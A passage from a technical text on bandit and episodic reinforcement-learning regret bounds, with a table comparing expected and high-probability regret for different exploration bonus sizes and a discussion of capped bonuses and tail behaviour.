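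The table gives this bound for ten arms with rewards between 0 and 1 (so σ = ½) and a million rounds. It omits the sum of the gaps, which is at most 9.

| c₁ relative to σ√(K/A) | Expected regret | Exceeded in at most 5% of runs | Exceeded in at most one run in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8,700 | 15,000 | 49,300 |
| Equal | 6,100 | 9,300 | 26,400 |
| Double | 6,600 | 8,200 | 16,800 |
| Four times | 10,400 | 11,200 | 15,500 |

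Doubling the bonus raises the bound on expected regret by about 8 per cent and lowers the one-in-a-million bound by more than a third. Doubling it again lowers the one-in-a-million bound only slightly and makes the bound on expected regret much worse.

In problems with several steps, a bonus c₁/n, with c₁ growing like √k in the episode number k, gives the optimal √K regret rate up to logarithms, again with a bound linear in log(1/δ). If there is a gap, the permitted shortfall can cause wrong choices only until it falls below about half the gap. Capping the bonus at c₂/√n, with c₂ of the usual Hoeffding size, reduces the regret's growth in K to log K on problems with a gap and keeps the √K rate in the worst case. However, the tail is heavier, because the regret bound then contains a power of 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). A larger c₂ reduces the exponent but increases the regret on problems with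 a gap.
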